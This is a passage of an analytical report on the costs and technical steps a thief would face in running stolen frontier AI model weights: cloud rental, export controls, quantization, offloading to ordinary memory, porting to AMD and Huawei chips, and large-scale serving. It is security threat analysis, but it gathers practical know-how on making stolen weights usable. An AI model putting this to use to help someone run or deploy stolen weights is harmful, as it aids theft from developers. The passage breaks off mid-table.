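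For a machine on the scale Moonshot recommends, AWS charged $761.90 an hour for 72 linked B200s, or about $6.7 million a year.

Buying makes sense for anyone who plans to run the model for long. Sellers rarely publish prices for an eight-chip B300 server, but a rough guess is $500,000. At that price, buying would break even with on-demand rental after about five months of continuous use. Electricity barely changes this, because a server that draws about 14 kilowatts uses less than $2 worth an hour at ten cents per kilowatt-hour. The owner also needs a room with enough power and cooling, and adding a second server means paying for fast network equipment.

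With RAND's break-in budget of $1,000, an amateur could rent the B300 server for seven hours, and a capable professional with $10,000 could rent it for just under three days. RAND's $1 million budget would cover more than nine months, and its $10 million budget would cover eight servers for a year.

These sums are tiny compared with the cost of training. Nevo puts the cost of training two 2023 models at $78 million and nearly $200 million, enough to rent the server for about 62 and 160 years. A year on the 72-chip machine would cost about 3% of the larger figure, and training a frontier model has probably become more expensive since 2023. Nevo was therefore right that the remaining costs are small for a single copy, but a thief with only a few thousand dollars could run K3 at full size for no more than a day or two.

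### Who can get the chips

Anyone with a working payment method can try to rent these machines. Under Hyperstack's instructions, a new customer creates an account, enters billing details and launches four identical servers. Supply may be a bigger obstacle than paperwork. According to the AWS guide, the newest machines are scarce and customers should reserve them. Customers pay in advance for reservations of one to 182 days, and one day on the 72-chip machine costs about $18,300.

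In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers. This would make it harder to rent anonymously, but it would not reveal which model a customer loads. A thief who rents machines still has to put the stolen file on someone else's computer and leave a record of payment, while a state, or a company with its own data centre, can avoid both.

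Export rules matter mainly for China. The United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips there since October 2022 and has changed the limits several times. Nvidia designed the H20 chip to comply with an earlier version of the rules, and Moonshot used H20s in some of its tests of K3. The H20 has more memory than an H100 and reads it faster, but calculates several times more slowly. Slower calculation is a serious handicap in training, but matters much less when running a model for a few users, where the limit is how fast the chip reads memory.

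Running a model also takes far fewer chips than training one. Training a frontier model takes many thousands, so export controls can slow it by making chips scarce. One copy of K3 needs between 8 and 32, few enough for a determined buyer to get through a reseller or rent abroad. China also makes its own accelerators, and vLLM's setup page already links to a version of K3 for Huawei's Ascend chips.

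## Shrinking the model to run on less

A thief who cannot get a server with eight B300s can shrink the model, move most of it into cheaper memory, or do both. People have done all of this with published models of about a trillion parameters, but it lowered quality, slowed the model down or took extra engineering work.

### How quantization works

Storing weights with fewer bits forces the software to round, because sixteen bits can represent about 65,000 different values and four bits only 16. The software rounds the weights in small blocks, each with its own scale.

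*Hardware-Native Joint Sparse-Quantization for Trillion-Scale Mixture-of-Experts* (Lee, Lee and Alistarh, 2026) uses a 4-bit format in which every stored number is 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6, or the negative of one of these. Each block of weights, usually 16 or 32, shares one scale. If the largest weight in a block, ignoring signs, is 0.60, the scale is 0.60 ÷ 6 = 0.1, because 6 is the largest number the format can store. The software divides each weight by 0.1 and stores the nearest allowed number. When the model runs, the engine multiplies the stored numbers by 0.1.

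| Original weight | Divided by 0.1 | Stored as | Restored weight | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 1.2 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| −0.60 | −6.0 | −6 | −0.60 | 0 |
| 0.31 | 3.1 | 3 | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| −0.45 | −4.5 | −4 | −0.40 | 0.05 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 |

These errors are tolerable because the model adds up thousands of such products at each step, and many of the errors cancel. One unusually large weight does more harm. If the second weight were −6.0, the scale would be 1, so 0.12 would become 0 and 0.31 would become 0.5. Small blocks limit that damage to a few neighbouring weights. With 2 bits, each weight has only four possible values, and the errors are much larger.

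### Before or after training

Anyone who holds the weights can quantize them after training. The simplest method is the rounding described above. Better methods also run sample text, called calibration data, through the model and adjust the rounded weights until each layer's output is close to the original.

A developer can instead train the model so that rounding its weights to low precision does little harm. Moonshot did this with Kimi K3's experts, which is why the published 4-bit file is the full-quality model. Nvidia did something similar with a smaller model, cutting its experts to about 2 bits and then training it further to recover some of the lost accuracy, as *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB* (2026) describes. A thief could in principle copy Nvidia's approach, using the stolen model as the teacher, but this training would need far more computing power than converting the weights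 to lower precision.

A thief with a 16-bit checkpoint can probably shrink it to about a quarter of its size fairly easily. This easy reduction isn't available if the developer already trained the experts in 4 bits.

### How much quality is lost

In *Quantitative Analysis of Performance Drop in DeepSeek Model Quantization*, Zhao, Shen and colleagues (2025) measured this on three 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek models. Their nine tests covered mathematics, science, programming and general knowledge. The original 8-bit weights take about 670 gigabytes, too much for a server with eight 80-gigabyte chips. The table shows the change in weighted average score from the 8-bit original to each compressed version.

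| Version | Size | Average bits per weight | R1 | V3 | V3-0324 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit | 377 GB | 4.82 | −0.7% | +0.5% | −0.8% |
| 3-bit, standard | 298 GB | 3.81 | −1.8% | −0.5% | −1.4% |
| 3-bit, mixed | 281 GB | 3.59 | −0.3% | +0.4% | −0.2% |
| 2-bit, standard | 228 GB | 2.91 | – | −8.9% | −11.4% |
| 2-bit, mixed | 212 GB | 2.70 | −0.9% | – | – |

The small gains are noise. The mixed versions spend extra bits on the most sensitive layers, which appears to work well, although nobody ran the two 2-bit versions on the same model. The losses also vary by task, which the averages don't show. With standard 2-bit weights, V3's score fell from 38 to 15 on a hard mathematics competition, but only from 88 to 84 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. A thief would therefore lose much more difficult reasoning ability than factual knowledge.

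Larger models seem to tolerate compression better. *MC#* (2025) found that compression losses shrank as models grew. In *Efficient Quantization of Mixture-of-Experts with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees* (2026), quantizing every expert to 2 bits cut the average score of the much smaller Mixtral from 72.7 to 58.7, a fall of 19%, though the tests differed from those Zhao and colleagues used.

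K3 starts at 4 bits, so compressing it further is harder. Unsloth offers copies of 861 and 594 gigabytes, against 1.56 terabytes for the original. The larger copy's top-ranked token matches the original's 90% of the time, and the smaller copy's matches 79% of the time. Unsloth calls this accuracy, but it measures agreement with the original, not how many tasks the copy can still do. A different token is often just a different wording, but the smaller copy differs about once every five tokens, and over a long chain of reasoning some of those differences will be mistakes.

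### What is harder with experts

Calibration works badly for experts that the model rarely uses. *EAQuant* (2025) found that, in three models, a few experts receive most of the tokens. The others receive too little sample text for the software to adjust their rounding properly. *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (2026) describes one remedy, in which the model writes its own calibration text and the software balances it across the experts.

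AtomicChat, another publisher of compressed models, could not calibrate on the full K3 model because its software did not yet run K3 on several GPUs and its 8-bit working copy, at nearly 3 terabytes, did not fit in ordinary memory. It used a 3-bit copy instead. The sample text still did not reach all 896 experts in each layer, and those it missed got default rounding.

Routers are also sensitive to rounding. A router scores every expert and picks those with the highest scores, and the scores near the cut-off are often almost equal. Even if the software doesn't compress the router itself, rounding elsewhere in the model changes the router's inputs, and a small change can alter which experts it picks. *EAC-MoE* (2025) found that 95.9% of the experts that lost their place after 2-bit compression still ranked in the top 16, so most had only narrowly missed being picked.

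*How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) compared compressed mixture-of-experts models with and without the original model's routing choices. At 4 bits, between 40% and 57% of routing decisions picked a different set of experts, but this accounted for only 7% to 15% of the changed outputs. Most of the changes came from the rounded weights. The two models tested were small, with 7 and 30 billion parameters.

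### MoESQ at a trillion parameters

Lee and colleagues' method, MoESQ, removes four of every eight expert weights, in a pattern that Nvidia's newest chips can process quickly, and stores the rest in 4 bits each. Counting the scaling factors and the record of which weights it kept, this takes 2.75 bits per original weight, compared with 4.5 for the published experts of Kimi K2.5, the largest model they tested.

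The compressed K2.5 kept 96.1% of the original's average score on six general tests and 91.4% on three harder reasoning tests. Its score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, fell from 89 to 76.

Lee and colleagues also found that the compressed model produced 1.18 times as many tokens per second as the fastest ordinary 4-bit version when eight B200s handled 500 short requests at once. Those conditions match a busy service, whereas a thief with one user would benefit mainly from the smaller file. Such a thief might do better with the simpler method of deleting half of the experts. That version used 2.25 bits per original weight and kept 98.0% of the score on the same general tests, but ran much more slowly under load.

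### Keeping the experts in ordinary memory

The other route is to leave the weights unchanged, or compress them only mildly, and store them on cheaper hardware. Mixture-of-experts models suit this approach because each token needs few of the weights. *PagedMoE* (2026) reports that each token in Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B needs only about 2% of the routed expert weights.

In *Achieving Cloud-Grade SLOs for Local Mixture-of-Experts Inference through CPU-GPU Hybrid Design*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) built a machine from two AMD server processors, 1.15 terabytes of ordinary memory and two Nvidia RTX 5090 gaming cards. They price ordinary memory at about $3 a gigabyte, compared with $30 for the memory on data-centre accelerators. The model's experts are stored in ordinary memory and run on the processors, while the gaming cards handle attention and the other parts that every token uses.

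This machine ran DeepSeek-R1 at 21.5 tokens a second at its original 8-bit precision and 28 tokens a second at 4-bit. It ran the trillion-parameter Kimi K2 at 22.4. Long prompts would overwhelm the processors, so the system streams the experts through the gaming cards, which lets it read 45,000 tokens in 30 seconds.

The machine has little capacity for more users. Different conversations use different experts, so each extra conversation adds to the memory traffic. Two users get about 17 tokens a second each, and six get fewer than 6 each. Wang and colleagues also expect generation speed on cheaper machines to fall roughly in proportion to memory speed. K3 would fit badly, because its file is larger than 1.15 terabytes and the parts that every token uses take about 110 gigabytes, while the two cards hold 64 gigabytes.

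### Eleven PCs, or one laptop

*Cascadia* (Berenbaum, Parij and Venkatachalam, 2026) describes splitting Inkling, a 975-billion-parameter model, across eleven Intel PCs connected by ordinary gigabit Ethernet. Each PC has 64 gigabytes of memory and no separate graphics card, and holds six of the model's 66 layers, with the expert weights stored at 4-bit precision. Each token passes through all eleven machines in turn.

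One user got about 8 tokens a second. This somewhat overstates the system's speed, because it predicts several tokens ahead when serving a single user, and the test prompts came from a small set of templates it had seen before. With two users, each got about 2.3 tokens a second. Total throughput peaked at 60 tokens a second across 88 users, or less than one each.

Long prompts are a worse problem. The system took 22 seconds to read about 1,000 tokens, 8 minutes for 16,000 and 110 minutes for 64,000. It did not finish a 128,000-token prompt in six hours. Berenbaum and colleagues trace the delays to attention code that keeps only one of each PC's sixteen processor cores busy, so better software could probably reduce the wait a lot. They checked that the model could find a code hidden in a long text, but ran no general test of quality. One of the researchers works for Intel, which makes the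 processors.

A single consumer machine can also run models of this size, but slowly. Unsloth's *Kimi K2 Thinking* reports that a 1.8-bit copy of that trillion-parameter model takes up 247 gigabytes and runs at one to two tokens a second with a 24-gigabyte graphics card and 256 gigabytes of ordinary memory. With less memory, the engine reads experts from disk as it needs them. Li (2026), in *DeepInfer-Mac*, used this method to run a 750-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on a MacBook Air with 24 gigabytes of memory. It produced between 0.21 and 0.72 tokens a second and took about five minutes to read a 3,764-token prompt. Li compressed most of the experts to between 2 and 4 bits and did not measure how much this reduced quality.

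Using only a few weights at a time has limited benefits on small devices. Alfarizy, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Does Mixture-of-Experts Actually Help Inference on Consumer and Edge Hardware?*, tested OLMoE, which has 6.9 billion parameters and uses 1.3 billion per token, against a dense model with 1 billion. OLMoE was 10% slower on a laptop. On an 8-gigabyte circuit board for embedded AI, it was 31% slower, used 2.1 times as much energy per token and filled the memory. They conclude that resource use on such hardware depends on the total number of parameters, not the number used per token.

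This claim is clearly right about memory but goes too far about speed. OLMoE was slower than one dense model, but it uses 30% more weights per token than that model, which could explain much of the gap. On both devices, it was faster than a dense model with 2 billion parameters. The study also covers only one small mixture-of-experts model.

### Which steps take skill

Running a compressed copy of a published model takes almost no skill. Unsloth's desktop program lets a user search for K3, download a compressed copy and start it with automatic settings. The smallest copy needs a machine with about 610 gigabytes of memory.

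Nobody has prepared a smaller copy of a stolen model, so the thief has to make one. If a public engine already supports the model's design, plain rounding only takes running a conversion program with a few options. It needs no calibration data, and Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that it is good enough at 4 bits. AtomicChat also made its 2.9-bit copy of K3 without calibration data, but it gives no quality scores for that copy.

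When a model is compressed below about 3 bits per weight, its quality depends heavily on how carefully the work is done. Unsloth compared its 594-gigabyte copy of K3 with someone else's 619-gigabyte copy on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. The original scores 1.46, Unsloth's copy scored 2.58, and the other copy scored 54.56. Unsloth has an interest in the result, but a favourable choice of test is unlikely to explain a gap this large. Before making the small version, the thief also needs a machine that can run the full model, or a lightly compressed copy of it, for calibration.

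The computing bill for compression is modest. Compressing K2.5 with MoESQ took 27.6 hours on eight B200s, or about $3,100 at the AWS price of $114 an hour. Custom kernels are a bigger obstacle. Lee and colleagues had to write one because no public kernel could run their format, and Cascadia and the hybrid machine also needed custom engine code. A thief can avoid most of this work by accepting less speed. On Wang and colleagues' hardware, two public engines ran the 4-bit R1 at 14 and 22 tokens a second, compared with 28 for the custom engine.

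Evaluation is the easiest step to skip, but someone who tries only short factual questions could easily miss the damage that compression can do. An older compression method that Lee and colleagues tried on K2.5 kept 82% of the original model's score on general tests but only 17% on reasoning tests. The compressed model often failed to stop. When asked for the remainder when 54 is divided by 6, it found the right answer early but continued for about 260,000 characters.

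### What slow output rules out

The table shows how long it takes to produce three amounts of text for one user, excluding the time to read the prompt. Ten thousand tokens is a plausible length for reasoning about one hard problem, and a million is an illustrative figure for a long task by an AI agent.

| Machine | Tokens per second | 400 tokens | 10,000 tokens | 1 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
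| MacBook Air, experts on disk | About 0.5 | 13 minutes | 5.6 hours | 23 days |
| Eleven PCs (Cascadia) | 8 | 50 seconds | 21 minutes | 35 hours |
| Two processors and two gaming cards | 21.5 | 19 seconds | 8 minutes | 13 hours |
| Sixteen GB300s, as vLLM measured for K3 | 118 | 3 seconds | 85 seconds | 2.4 hours |

The models differ, so this is only a rough comparison. K3 defaults to the highest of its three reasoning effort levels, so even a simple question can take a long time on a slow machine.

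The laptop is too slow for agent work or for anything that needs many attempts, such as searching a large program for security flaws. The PCs would have difficulty even processing the program's code. The hybrid machine could run one agent at a tolerable pace, but not the hundreds that a research programme or a large fraud operation might need. None of these machines could support a business selling access to the model. But slowness is little protection against someone who needs only a few answers, because they can leave the machine running overnight.

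## Running the model on chips it was not built for

A checkpoint's weights are numbers, so any maker's accelerator can do the arithmetic if it has enough memory. Programmers usually write the plain version of a model in PyTorch, a framework that translates each standard operation into instructions for Nvidia, AMD or Huawei chips, so that version moves fairly easily between them. The fast version is harder to move because it depends on kernels that engineers wrote for one family of chips. Anyone who adapts, or ports, it to another family has to deal with several differences between the chips.

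| What differs | Example | What the port has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Kernels | Programs in CUDA, Nvidia's software platform, do not run on AMD or Huawei chips | Rewrite them, or fall back on slower general code |
| Number formats | AMD's MI250 has no circuits for 4-bit arithmetic | Convert the weights to numbers the chip can multiply |
| Memory layout | Some AMD kernels expect the weights in a shuffled order | Rearrange the weights while loading them |
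| Links between chips | Nvidia's largest systems join 72 chips with very fast links, its ordinary servers only eight | Split the model differently and change how the chips exchange data |

Falling back on general code can be extremely slow. In *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time*, Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, on AMD's MI355X on the model's release day in April 2026. Much of the model ran on general PyTorch code, and each user got one or two tokens a second. At that speed, 10,000 tokens of reasoning would take between one and a half and three hours. Within about a month, AMD's engineers had raised the total output more than a hundredfold, almost entirely by replacing the general code with kernels for the chip.

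### Which chips the closed models run on

Anthropic stated in April 2026 that it trains and runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium, Google's TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs. Google said in December 2024 that it had trained and run Gemini 2.0 entirely on its own TPUs.

OpenAI calls Nvidia's chips and Microsoft's computing power foundational to its growth, and now also lists Amazon, AMD, Broadcom and Cerebras as suppliers, but the list doesn't show which models run on which chips. One known case is GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, a lightweight coding model that OpenAI put on Cerebras chips in early 2026. According to *Cerebras*, a newsletter article about the chipmaker, OpenAI had previously run production models only on Nvidia hardware. OpenAI has also designed its own inference chip with Broadcom. SemiAnalysis found that, on several public models, this chip outperformed every Nvidia, AMD and Google chip SemiAnalysis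 had tested.

A thief with Nvidia GPUs is best placed to run stolen weights. Anthropic's and OpenAI's engineers have already made their models run well on that hardware, and public Nvidia kernels cover many of the standard parts. Anthropic's statement doesn't mention AMD or Huawei chips, so a thief with only those chips would probably be the first to run Claude on them.

Stealing the developer's code along with the weights helps less if the code was written for chips other than the thief's. SemiAnalysis reports that on Trainium, Anthropic uses its own inference engine and writes all its own kernels. A thief could run that code only on Trainium, which Amazon rents out through its cloud. A large Trainium server costs about a quarter as much per hour as one with eight B300s, but there is little public software for it. *Open-Weight Frontier Models on AWS* notes that in August 2026 Amazon's list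 of supported models included Llama and Qwen3 but no Kimi, GLM, MiniMax or DeepSeek model, and describes adding one as "a real engineering project".

Even a model's developer can make mistakes when adapting it to different chips. InfoQ (2025) quotes Anthropic as saying that each kind of chip needs its own optimizations and that the company holds all versions to strict standards of equivalence. In 2025, however, a fault in the compiler that turns code into instructions for Google's TPUs affected requests to Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

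### Ports to AMD chips

Kimi K2.5 runs on AMD chips, but without some of AMD's optimized code. The model's attention has 64 parallel parts, called heads, and AMD's optimized attention kernels work only with 16 or 128 heads per chip. Splitting the model across eight chips would put eight heads on each, so the cloud company Vultr tells customers to use four MI325X chips, which puts 16 on each. Each of these chips has 256 gigabytes of memory. The optimized kernels had problems with K2.5 even then, so Vultr turns off the AMD library that contains them. When Vultr wrote its instructions, the model also needed a test build of vLLM. These workarounds make the model slower and less convenient to run, but Vultr still ran stress tests with up to 1,000 simultaneous requests.

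vLLM's code for Kimi K3 has separate Nvidia and AMD versions where the hardware differs. Before launch, vLLM's engineers called the AMD version initial and said more tuning would follow. K3 ran on eight AMD MI355X chips on launch day, but vLLM's headline speeds are all for Nvidia hardware. On Nvidia chips, a small extra model that predicts several tokens ahead roughly tripled the speed for one user, to 370 tokens a second.

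DeepSeek V4 Pro went worse at first, partly because of number formats. DeepSeek published the weights in a mixture of 4-bit and 8-bit numbers. The MI355X can calculate with both, but its software could not yet use that file, so Shan and colleagues had to test an all-8-bit copy. Converting to 8-bit roughly doubles the memory that the experts take, and K3 would no longer fit on eight MI355X chips if it were converted this way. Running V4 Pro across several AMD servers still did not work when Shan and colleagues published their results in June.

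AMD may also have started late. *Part 2*, a newsletter article on what V4 means for the chipmakers, reports that DeepSeek gave early access for tuning to Huawei but not to American chipmakers. If so, AMD's first month gives a rough idea of how a large, expert team does without advance help from the model's developer. The team had a working version at once and a good one after some weeks. But it also had DeepSeek's published code and paper, which a thief might not have.

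Huang (2026), in *DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a*, ported V4 Flash, a smaller model with 284 billion parameters, to a much older chip, AMD's MI250 from 2021. SGLang already supported V4 on newer AMD chips, so Huang had code to start from. An early version produced about 60 tokens a second, but its results were wrong. One kernel returned only zeros, and after Huang replaced it, another returned its results in shuffled blocks of 16. Huang fixed the order without slowing the model by rearranging the weights once, during loading. The first correct version produced only about 15 tokens a second.

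Huang then recovered the speed gradually. The MI250 can't multiply 4-bit numbers directly, but it multiplies 8-bit whole numbers quickly. Every value in the 4-bit format, such as 0.5, 1.5 or 6, becomes a whole number when doubled, so the software can convert the weights exactly while the model runs. Converting them in advance was slower because the chip then had to read twice as much data. The largest gain came from faster code for exchanging results between chips, which raised the speed from about 26 to 60 tokens a second. By August, two MI250s were producing about 75 tokens a second, and in September four of them produced 89 for one user and more than 1,300 in total for 64 users.

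That is fast enough for nearly any purpose a small group might have. It is less certain that the model is as good as the original. Huang compared many intermediate results with slow reference calculations and checked that the model could still name the capital of France. He ran no broad test of quality, and he warns that the checks do not prove full equivalence.

Wrong results also occur on familiar chips. Part of TensorRT-LLM, Nvidia's engine, could handle only models that represent each token with 4,096 numbers, as V4 Flash does. V4 Pro uses 7,168, so a built-in check stopped it with an error message. Nvidia's engineers removed the check without fixing the cause. Shan and colleagues report that for more than a week, the engine ran V4 Pro on default settings without crashing but produced corrupted text. Shan's team eventually wrote the fix.

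### DeepSeek V4 on Huawei's Ascend

Huawei's port of V4 is the best evidence of what China could do with a stolen model. Chow and Chen report in *Huawei, DeepSeek strengthen China’s AI self-reliance with collaboration on V4 model* that Huawei's engineers worked closely with DeepSeek before the release and presented the result in a livestream hours after it. Shan and colleagues report that DeepSeek has served part of its official service from Huawei chips since launch day. When DeepSeek launched V3 and R1 a year earlier, they worked only with Nvidia's software. TrendForce reports that several other Chinese chipmakers also had V4 ready on V4's launch day.

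DeepSeek did some of the work itself. Its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), describes sending the data for one group of experts while another group calculates, so that chips spend less time waiting. DeepSeek tested this method on both Nvidia and Huawei chips and found it 1.50 to 1.73 times as fast as strong versions without it. These figures do not compare Huawei chips with Nvidia chips. DeepSeek published the Nvidia version of the code, and Huawei published its own guide to running V4 on its Ascend chips.

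Nobody has yet published a fair comparison of speed. Shan and colleagues wrote in June that they had measured V4 on Huawei's chips and would compare it with Nvidia's H200 and B200 in a later article. Huawei's benchmark for V4's multi-token prediction gives the time per step, which readers have to convert themselves because a step can yield more than one token. Nvidia reports that the same group's tests show more than 150 tokens a second per user for V4 Pro on a 72-chip GB200 system.

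V4 is also a favourable case because DeepSeek designed it partly with Ascend in mind. No American developer is likely to have done that.

Yu (2026), in *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference*, describes using Ascend chips without such a partnership. Yu, at the Chinese University of Hong Kong's Shenzhen campus, ran V4 Flash on sixteen older Ascend 910 chips, both as a text model and joined to an image-reading component from another model. This required twelve source code changes to the Ascend version of vLLM. The text version used 8-bit weights and took up about 300 gigabytes, compared with 160 for DeepSeek's own files.

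Several faults gave no warning. When Yu divided the image model's layers between two groups of chips, the software merged streams of data that should have stayed separate, and the model kept running but produced corrupted output. Other faults appeared only with the first real request, after the service had seemed to start normally. Yu switched off several speed features to get correct results. The chips also crashed occasionally under load, so a separate program checked the service every 30 seconds and restarted it when necessary. In the text service, total output peaked at about four simultaneous streams of requests and fell sharply at six.

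Both systems eventually worked. The image model scored 57.8% on MMMU, a test of university-level questions with pictures, at least as high as in its original software. Yu concludes that most of the cost of using these chips is engineering effort rather than hardware, but doesn't report how many hours the work took. Yu also chose unusually difficult combinations of features, so the study probably overstates the difficulty of running a standard model, though a stolen frontier model may well be just as unusual.

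Newer Ascend chips also need a lot of tuning. In *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), a team at the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute trained V4 Pro further on Ascend 910C chips. With the public recipe, the chips did useful arithmetic at 11.67% of their theoretical maximum rate, and the team raised this to 34.22%. V4's attention, which reads only selected pieces of the earlier text, took about a quarter of the computing time, mostly because the chips were fetching scattered data while their arithmetic units sat largely idle. The percentages are for training, but scattered reading is also a problem in inference.

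### Who could get the same help

Most of the fast ports relied on the chipmakers' own engineers. AMD's staff rewrote the kernels for V4, Nvidia's wrote some of the fastest parts of K3's code, and Huawei's adapted V4 before its public release. Shan and colleagues estimate that tuning V4 for all these chips took thousands of engineering hours. Chipmakers do this work for published models because it helps sell chips, and much of the resulting code is public. A thief can download that code but is unlikely to get Nvidia's or AMD's help with debugging a stolen model.

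A Chinese state operation is the exception, because it could turn to Huawei. The port would probably take longer than V4's did, because Huawei would not have the model's designers to help, as it did with V4, and the operation would have to let more people know about the theft. But China also has Nvidia chips. Its engineers could run the model on those first and then compare the Ascend version with it layer by layer, which is how Yu recommends catching silent errors. For large-scale use, chip supply is a bigger constraint than software. Chow and Chen report that DeepSeek warned at launch that V4's capacity would be limited until Huawei shipped its new 950PR systems in quantity in the second half of 2026. One private copy would need only a tiny share of that supply.

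States such as Russia, Iran and North Korea have no comparable chip industry. Their simplest option is to buy Nvidia chips through intermediaries or rent them abroad, and Claude or GPT could run on those chips without being ported to unfamiliar hardware. A stolen Gemini would be harder to run. Google itself rents out TPUs, so a thief would probably prefer Nvidia chips and have to write an Nvidia version of the software, starting with slow, general code. If such a state bought Huawei's Ascend chips instead, it could use the software that Huawei began publishing in August 2025, but it would get help from Huawei's engineers only if Huawei or the Chinese government agreed.

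A criminal group would most likely rent Nvidia servers too. Older or unusual chips make sense mainly for someone who can't rent or wants to avoid leaving a record. Huang's port suggests that one very skilled person could get a model running on them within months. Huang found the shuffled blocks by comparing the fast kernel with a slow, direct calculation of the same step. A thief could make the same comparison, but only after working out exactly what the model is supposed to calculate.

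## Serving the model to many users or agents

A server that answers one person at a time leaves most of its chips' computing capacity unused. Batching, or running many requests at once, lets the requests share each read of the weights from memory. Openzeka (2026), a Turkish distributor of Nvidia hardware, ran Kimi K3 on eight B300s using vLLM's public instructions. A single user got 101 tokens a second. With 64 users, each got about 27, but the server produced 1,759 in total, 17 times as much.

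Openzeka's prompts and answers were only 128 tokens long, so they took up little memory. With prompts of about 8,000 tokens, SGLang can run at most 101 requests at once on the same kind of server, because the space for K3's per-conversation summaries runs out. AI agents are even harder to serve, because they work through long tasks and keep their whole history in context. Umans, a small self-funded hosting company, put K3 online the day the weights came out and described its first week in *Kimi K3 from day zero* (2026). The company's first working system, vLLM on sixteen B200s, could safely run two agents at once. With four or eight, the cache filled up and the system stopped making progress.

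Umans then ran SGLang on the same sixteen chips and split each conversation across all of them. This made room for 22.7 million tokens, or about 150 agents with 150,000 tokens of history each. But the chips produced at most about 430 tokens a second in total, so 150 agents writing at once would get fewer than three tokens a second each.

### Spreading and balancing the experts

Big operators spread a model's experts over many chips and pool the requests from all the chips, so that batches are large enough to keep every expert busy. DeepSeek did this for its V3 model, released in December 2024. According to Huang and colleagues, the part of the system that generated answers used 320 GPUs for 256 experts. Each expert had its own GPU, and most of the other 64 GPUs held spare copies of the busiest experts.

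The spare copies matter because a layer is finished only when its slowest expert is:

time for a step = the largest value of (tokens sent to an expert ÷ GPUs holding that expert)

If 255 experts receive 100 tokens each and one receives 300, the other GPUs wait for the one handling 300. Two extra copies of that expert would cut the processing time to a third. Demand shifts with the topics users ask about, so DeepSeek reassigned the spare copies about every ten minutes. Reassigning them much more often would waste time, because a GPU has to load new weights whenever it changes experts.

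In July 2025, engineers ran the trillion-parameter model Kimi K2 on 128 H200s. According to LMSYS's *Deploying Kimi K2 with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025), twelve of the sixteen servers generated the answers, at 288,000 tokens a second. Those twelve held K2's 384 experts and 96 spare copies, five per chip. An earlier system of this kind, for DeepSeek R1 on 96 H100s, had produced five times as much output as one that simply split every layer across chips. Nvidia lent the 128 chips for K2, and Moonshot's staff helped with the tuning.

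Spreading the experts also creates network traffic, which vLLM's engineers warn can limit each user's speed. When K3 came out, they still listed better balancing between experts as future work.

### Reading prompts and writing answers

A model can process all the tokens of a prompt together, so reading a prompt mostly requires arithmetic. It has to write the answer one token at a time, which mostly requires fast memory. When the same chips do both, a long new prompt can delay other users' answers. On a single B300 server, Umans saw answers pause for up to 22 seconds. After Umans set the engine to read prompts in pieces while it continued writing answers, the longest pause was 1.26 seconds.

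The more thorough solution is to give each job its own chips. Umans used one B300 server for reading and another for writing. Together they produced 1,163 tokens a second for 64 users, and each answer, once begun, arrived at 32 tokens a second or more. A single server doing both jobs reached 907 tokens a second under heavy load. The second server made answers steadier but added little output, so output per chip fell.

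The operator also has to divide the chips in the right proportion between reading prompts and writing answers. The K2 system's four reading servers processed 224,000 tokens a second. With the test's 2,000-token prompts and 100-token answers, they could read 112 prompts a second, enough for only 11,200 tokens of answers. The writing servers could produce 25 times that, so LMSYS evidently measured each group at its own maximum. Its cost of $0.21 per million output tokens covers only the writing chips, at $2.30 an hour each. With fresh prompts of that length, output would cost about $2 per million tokens even with the best division of the chips.

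In July 2026, LMSYS reached 2,808 tokens a second per GPU with Kimi K3, or about 45,000 in total, using eight GPUs to process prompts and eight to generate text. LMSYS calls this "total throughput", so it probably includes prompt tokens, in which case the model generated far fewer than 45,000 new tokens a second.

How an operator splits the model across chips also makes a large difference to its speed. SGLang's engineers tried four layouts on sixteen GB200s and processed between 1,652 and 4,550 prompt tokens a second per chip. The best layout gave each chip a few whole layers and passed the prompts from chip to chip. With fewer than about eight requests, however, some chips were idle and another layout was faster.

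Separating the two jobs creates new ways to fail. The reading chips must send both the cache and K3's summaries, in the right order, to chips that may divide their memory differently. vLLM's engineers also had to clear any memory that the transfer did not fill, so that data from an earlier request could not leak into a new one.

An agent sends its history again at every step, so the system can avoid a lot of rereading by sending each request to chips that still have that history in memory. Nvidia's *Agentic Coding Throughput Stack* describes a test of Kimi K2.5 on 24 GB200s that began by sending requests to each server in turn. Nvidia then roughly tripled the output per chip by adding routing by history, drafting, separate reading and writing, and cheaper memory for the cache.

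### Drafting with a small model

In drafting, also called speculative decoding, a small model quickly predicts the next several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass. Only the tokens before the first rejection are kept, so the large model still determines the output. With one user, checking adds little time because the chips are mostly waiting for data from memory. In a busy system, checking uses computing capacity that other users' requests need.

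| Test of drafting on K3 | Requests at once | Output compared with no drafting |
|---|---|---|
| LMSYS, from about 113 to 423 tokens a second | 1 | 3.7 times |
| vLLM, from 118 to 370 | 1 | 3.1 times |
| Openzeka, with vLLM | 1 | 1.9 times |
| Openzeka, with vLLM | 16 | No change |
| Umans, with SGLang and agent traffic | 8 | 27% less |
| Openzeka, with vLLM | 64 | 59% less |

Umans's result was poor because the engine checked eight positions at each step but produced only 1.2 tokens from them on average. The draft model also reduced the memory available for conversations by 80%. LMSYS found a partial remedy: estimate how likely each guess is to be accepted, and drop the unlikely ones before checking. With 256 requests at once, this raised output by 68% on chat and 24% on mathematics, compared with checking every guess.

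The gain also depends on how predictable the text is. In vLLM's tests, K3 generated about 4.7 tokens per step on predictable text such as code, and 2.6 on creative writing.

Moonshot did not release a draft model with K3, so two companies, Inferact and RadixArk, each trained one. A thief would have to steal the developer's draft model, train a new one on the stolen model's output, or serve the model without one.

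### What tuning is worth

LMSYS's record of its work on K3 shows unusually clearly how much skilled engineers add. It lists the speed gains for one user, before drafting.

| Change | Gain in tokens per second |
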